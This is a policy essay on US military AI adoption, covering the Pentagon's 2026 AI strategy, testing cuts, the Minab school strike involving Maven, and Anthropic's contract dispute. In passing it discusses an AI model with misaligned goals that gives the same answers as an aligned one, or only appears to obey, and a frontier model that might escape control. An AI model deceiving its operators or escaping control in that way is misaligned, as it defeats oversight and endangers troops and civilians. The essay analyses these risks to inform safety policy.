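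Even a simple fault is hard to notice if it is rare. Suppose a targeting system wrongly recommends one target in 1,000. An officer who checks 50 recommendations has a 95 per cent chance of finding no mistake, and will probably conclude that the system works. A campaign with 13,000 targets would still include about 13 mistakes. Testers would need about 3,000 consecutive error-free cases to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. Those cases would also have to resemble those of a real war, and no single unit has the time or reason to run such a test.

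*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, defines four properties that military AI should have. Reliability is performing as required under given conditions, and robustness is maintaining that performance in other conditions. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system. Steerability, the property closest to alignment, is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Users can judge reliability from daily work, but they can hardly judge steerability that way, because a model with the wrong goals may give the same answers as one with the right goals.

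### Why commanders might insist on testing

Steckler argues that soldiers and senior leaders will use AI only as far as they trust it. If that is right, a force that skips tests gets its systems sooner but uses them less. During fighting with the Houthis of Yemen in 2024, a warship's captain put off an AI update because of doubts that Steckler blames on missing doctrine and training. The case shows that trust matters, but it doesn't show that more testing would have made the captain trust the update.

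Other examples concern testing more directly. Switchblade drones did badly in Ukraine partly because their makers and buyers had tested them too little against electronic jamming. Lockheed won the contract for THAAD, an American missile-defence system, in 1992 and began tests in 1995. After years of failures, it told Congress that it had rushed development and quality control. The Army did not get its first system until 2008. In Vietnam, the hasty introduction of the M-16 rifle left marines with a weapon that often jammed.

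Steckler would drop some tests. Units could try out cheap drones at the front and discard the bad ones, as Ukrainian units do. For systems that carry out complex operations, Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise testing, with staff who attack the AI as an enemy would, by poisoning its training data and fooling its sensors. Soldiers would also be able to report equipment failures anonymously. But testing accounts for 21 per cent of the development cost of fixed-wing aircraft and 15 per cent for guided weapons, according to a RAND report that Steckler cites, so it is an obvious place for officials in a hurry to save money.

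*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) applies the argument about trust to language models. If nobody has worked out where a model fails, its operators learn to distrust it and work around it. A model can also be good at one task and bad at another. The paper cites a test in which leading models gave false answers to 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. The test dates from April 2025, and current models may do much better, but operators still need to know which tasks a model does badly.

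Ukrainian drone makers seem to trust AI about as much as its results justify. One of them, Matviyuk, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting would catch less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. Similarly, Pentagon figures published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. A pilot sees at once when a drone misses, so makers of unreliable software lose customers.

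This reward for reliability disappears if people trust AI too easily, because a force can then skip tests, adopt quickly and discover the faults during a war. Kane and Chaudhry also warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, which they think is worse when a model writes fluently and gives exact coordinates. The rapid spread of GenAI.mil suggests that distrust has done little to slow the Pentagon's office use of AI.

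### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Pentagon's AI strategy is the clearest evidence that a race to integrate AI can work against safety. The Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, issued it on 9 January. In it, the department's head, Pete Hegseth, tells senior leaders to treat "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables" and says that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

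The strategy does not define "imperfect alignment". The phrase could refer to AI whose goals differ from those of its users or, in the usual management sense, to offices that have not all agreed on a plan. Either way, the rest of the strategy leaves little doubt that speed is the priority. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" the department must eliminate, along with rules on data sharing, contracts and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. The department must also be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release.

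Hegseth makes that 30-day limit "a primary procurement criterion" for models. The only other criterion he calls primary is objectivity, by which he means that a model answers truthfully without "ideological tuning". He sets no comparable criterion for reliability. Officials are to decide future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. Judging systems by their effect on missions could reward reliable AI, if the department finds a good way to measure that effect.

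Hegseth has serious reasons for wanting to deploy AI quickly. He expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future and wants the United States to keep its lead in integrating it. Commercial models improve so fast that a force with a year-old model may have a worse tool than an ordinary civilian has. He also says these models are becoming "more robust every day", so a delay could leave troops with a weaker and less reliable one. He wants small teams to try AI in the field and get feedback within days, so that they learn from failures early.

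Hegseth also tells the department to redesign its work around AI instead of adding AI to existing routines. Both this and his emphasis on field trials, which served the British well at Biggin Hill, agree with the interwar evidence. But such trials reveal faults that people notice within days. They are a poor way to find an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases, and they would probably miss misaligned goals.

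His instruction to weigh risks "as if we were at war" is harder to defend. Steckler grants that for a country fighting for its survival, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early. In peacetime, an extra month of testing causes no deaths at the front, and the force still has time to use what it learns.

### What the Pentagon has waived or cut

Kane and Chaudhry report that the board can waive requirements on testing, contracts and hiring, but they do not name any test that it has waived. They credit the Pentagon with removing barriers that should have gone long ago. The board cannot waive requirements set by statute, and Steckler notes that American law requires field tests of weapons and equipment "under realistic combat conditions".

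The largest known cut to testing came before the strategy. By Steckler's account, a Pentagon memorandum of May 2025 reduced the staff of the department's testing office by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent. Two former heads of testing warned that the armed forces would get new tools that fail when it matters most. The cut affected the testing of every kind of weapon, not just AI, but it left far fewer people to examine AI when the Pentagon was about to buy much more of it.

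The Pentagon has not moved as fast as its strategy called for. The strategy gave priority AI projects until July 2026 to hold their first demonstrations. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' progress. They think the Pentagon needs trained staff, policies and test sites before AI can spread beyond a few enthusiastic offices. The missed deadline is consistent with that view, though ambitious projects miss deadlines for many reasons.

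Trump's June memorandum dropped the requirement for several layers of review before deployment but kept the language on human accountability and civil liberties (Small Wars Journal, 2026). It also changed who does the testing. Under President Biden, developers could volunteer their frontier models for testing by a civilian standards body. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the new approach moves testing inside the national security agencies and makes reliability and control part of a supplier's contract. A contract is easier to enforce than a voluntary arrangement, but the agencies that judge the tests are now the same ones that are in a hurry to deploy.

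The memorandum gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. Kane and Chaudhry complain that it assigned no office or money to making AI dependable. Their complaint is only partly fair, because the memorandum names the officials who must write the methods. But it made a planned test range for AI depend on funding from Congress.

### The school at Minab

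The strike on the primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, came on the first day of the war. A United Nations fact-finding mission found that two American cruise missiles had killed 157 people there, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other death counts range from 168 to more than 175. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

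The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the school's site had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Most of what is known about the mistake comes from unnamed American officials. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV summarised their account in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) (roughly, "Pentagon investigators: a series of US errors led to the attack on an Iranian school"). Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The people choosing targets may therefore never have seen this warning, rather than seen it and ignored it.

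Military records still described the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility when the war began. According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, sources said that Maven recommended the school, among other sites, for attack. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, had expected Maven to flag old or contradictory information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence. If both accounts are right, those staff were relying on a check that Palantir had never promised.

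This was a failure of integration more than of the software. A test of Maven alone would probably have found that it handled its data correctly. To expose the problem, testers would have had to run an outdated record through the whole process, from database to final approval, and see whether anyone caught it.

How much AI contributed is uncertain. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people working from old information. Unless they compared recent photographs with older ones, human reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the target. A purely human process can fail in the same way. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav military agency, and their databases did not show where the embassy had moved.

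Speed may still have made the mistake more likely. Maven had cut the time needed to compile target lists from hours to minutes, which left less time for anyone to look at a recent photograph. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their role. Those cuts would have weakened a slower campaign too, but a staff approving 1,000 targets in a day needed the specialists' review more.

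Accounts conflict on Claude's role. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in selecting the school. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes that a person made the final decision, but this is his own assessment, not a result of the inquiry.

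Nobody outside the government knows who should have checked the record, or whether anyone looked at a recent image before approving the strike. Central Command declined to discuss AI's role while the inquiry continued, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold back the findings until after the November elections. Officials had still not released the findings in late October.

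Even so, Central Command responded by tightening its targeting procedures and using AI more widely to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This is some evidence that visible failures lead to safer use, but only after a disaster. With the new checks, staff could also repeat the mistake of assuming that software will catch whatever they miss.

Minab also shows a weakness in the argument that users reward reliability. The missiles appear to have hit their intended target, and Maven had sped up the work as intended. To the operators, nothing seemed to fail until reports of the deaths arrived. The victims were not users, so they could not reject the system. A force has a more direct and stronger interest in AI that does not endanger its own troops than in AI that protects strangers.

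### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also insist on limits that its customer would not choose. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but later negotiations over how the Pentagon could use Claude failed, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for every lawful purpose. Under Hegseth's strategy, officials had already been required to put the words "any lawful use" into all contracts for AI services within 180 days.

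The government declared Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain. It also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company and told military contractors they could not do even unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco permanently blocked these measures. She called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found it to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. The government planned to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

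This reversal was only partial, because the Pentagon had also used a second legal designation, which an appeals court in Washington upheld by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued integration into its systems as a security risk. The ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. In October, 17 former officials from both parties asked the court to reconsider, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop.

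Integration had given each side power over the other. Until 1 May, only one company, evidently Anthropic, had frontier models cleared for the Pentagon's most secret networks. Central Command was using Claude in a war, so losing it suddenly would have hurt the military. The government's threat was probably larger, because many big companies do some work for the Pentagon, and Anthropic stood to lose far more than $200 million if they all had to stop dealing with it.

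On 1 May, the Pentagon then cleared seven more companies for its most secret networks, and by September it was close to moving all its classified AI work away from Anthropic, with October as the target (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Even on an accelerated schedule, the change would take at least five months after the alternatives were cleared, so replacing the model in a working system can take much longer than a month.

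Having eight suppliers protects the Pentagon if one company fails or refuses, and it lets officials compare models for reliability. It also means a company that insists on a limit can expect to lose the work to a competitor. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon has not expanded its capacity to evaluate models to keep up with the number of suppliers.

Trump's memorandum reduces suppliers' power further. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. Restricting companies' access has a safety benefit, since a company that could switch off targeting software during a battle might get soldiers killed, and so might a hacker who stole its access. But developers also use this access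 to repair faults they discover later. They can still do so with approval, so safety depends heavily on how fast the government responds when a developer reports a hidden danger.

Limits on autonomous weapons can contain the damage from misaligned goals, although they don't replace checks for such goals. A person who has to approve each strike may catch an error that nobody found in testing. If suppliers cannot require this approval, law and policy have to provide the protection. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Steckler considers deliberately loose. The memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that it is still unsettled whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress has the authority to set such limits.

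### Which safety work pays for itself

A military that wants its people to rely on AI has good reason to pay for reliability, protection against jamming and hacking, and training on where a model fails. It also has reason to pay for controls that let an officer stop a system or trace what it did, and these controls help against misaligned goals too. Commanders want AI that follows orders, which creates some demand for steerability, but a buyer who judges by results may be satisfied with a model that only appears to obey.

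Protecting civilians depends more on rules, because civilians do not choose the equipment. Judging by Minab, the rules also need staff to apply them. Catching rare failures takes rules too, because each unit would rather leave the 3,000 tests to another. A central testing office can run them once for the whole force, so cutting that office probably does more harm than letting units skip their own minor checks.

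Developers are mostly responsible for dealing with misaligned goals, because they control the training and can examine the model's inner workings. Buyers could pay for this work by making it a condition of sale, and they could cite the memorandum's language on steerability to justify it. But an unexamined model adds as much to an adoption count as a carefully examined one. The memorandum tells agencies to prioritize research on steerability and control but doesn't promise funds.

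Haste in deployment is probably less dangerous than haste in frontier research. Armed forces can withdraw a bad tool, and the people using it will often report its faults. A developer racing to build a stronger model gets no such reports before release, and may be unable to withdraw a model powerful enough to escape control. This difference shrinks as armed forces give AI more authority, because a hidden fault can do more damage inside a weapons network than in a laboratory.

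The Pentagon's 30-day rule also encourages both kinds of haste. It makes newness a reason to buy a model, so a developer that spends three extra months looking for hidden dangers may lose sales to a rival with a newer release. It also leaves the military little time for such checks after release. Elbaum's proposal to give the Pentagon new models before the public would help if officials used the head start for testing. With three months of early access, they could test for about four months and still meet the deadline.
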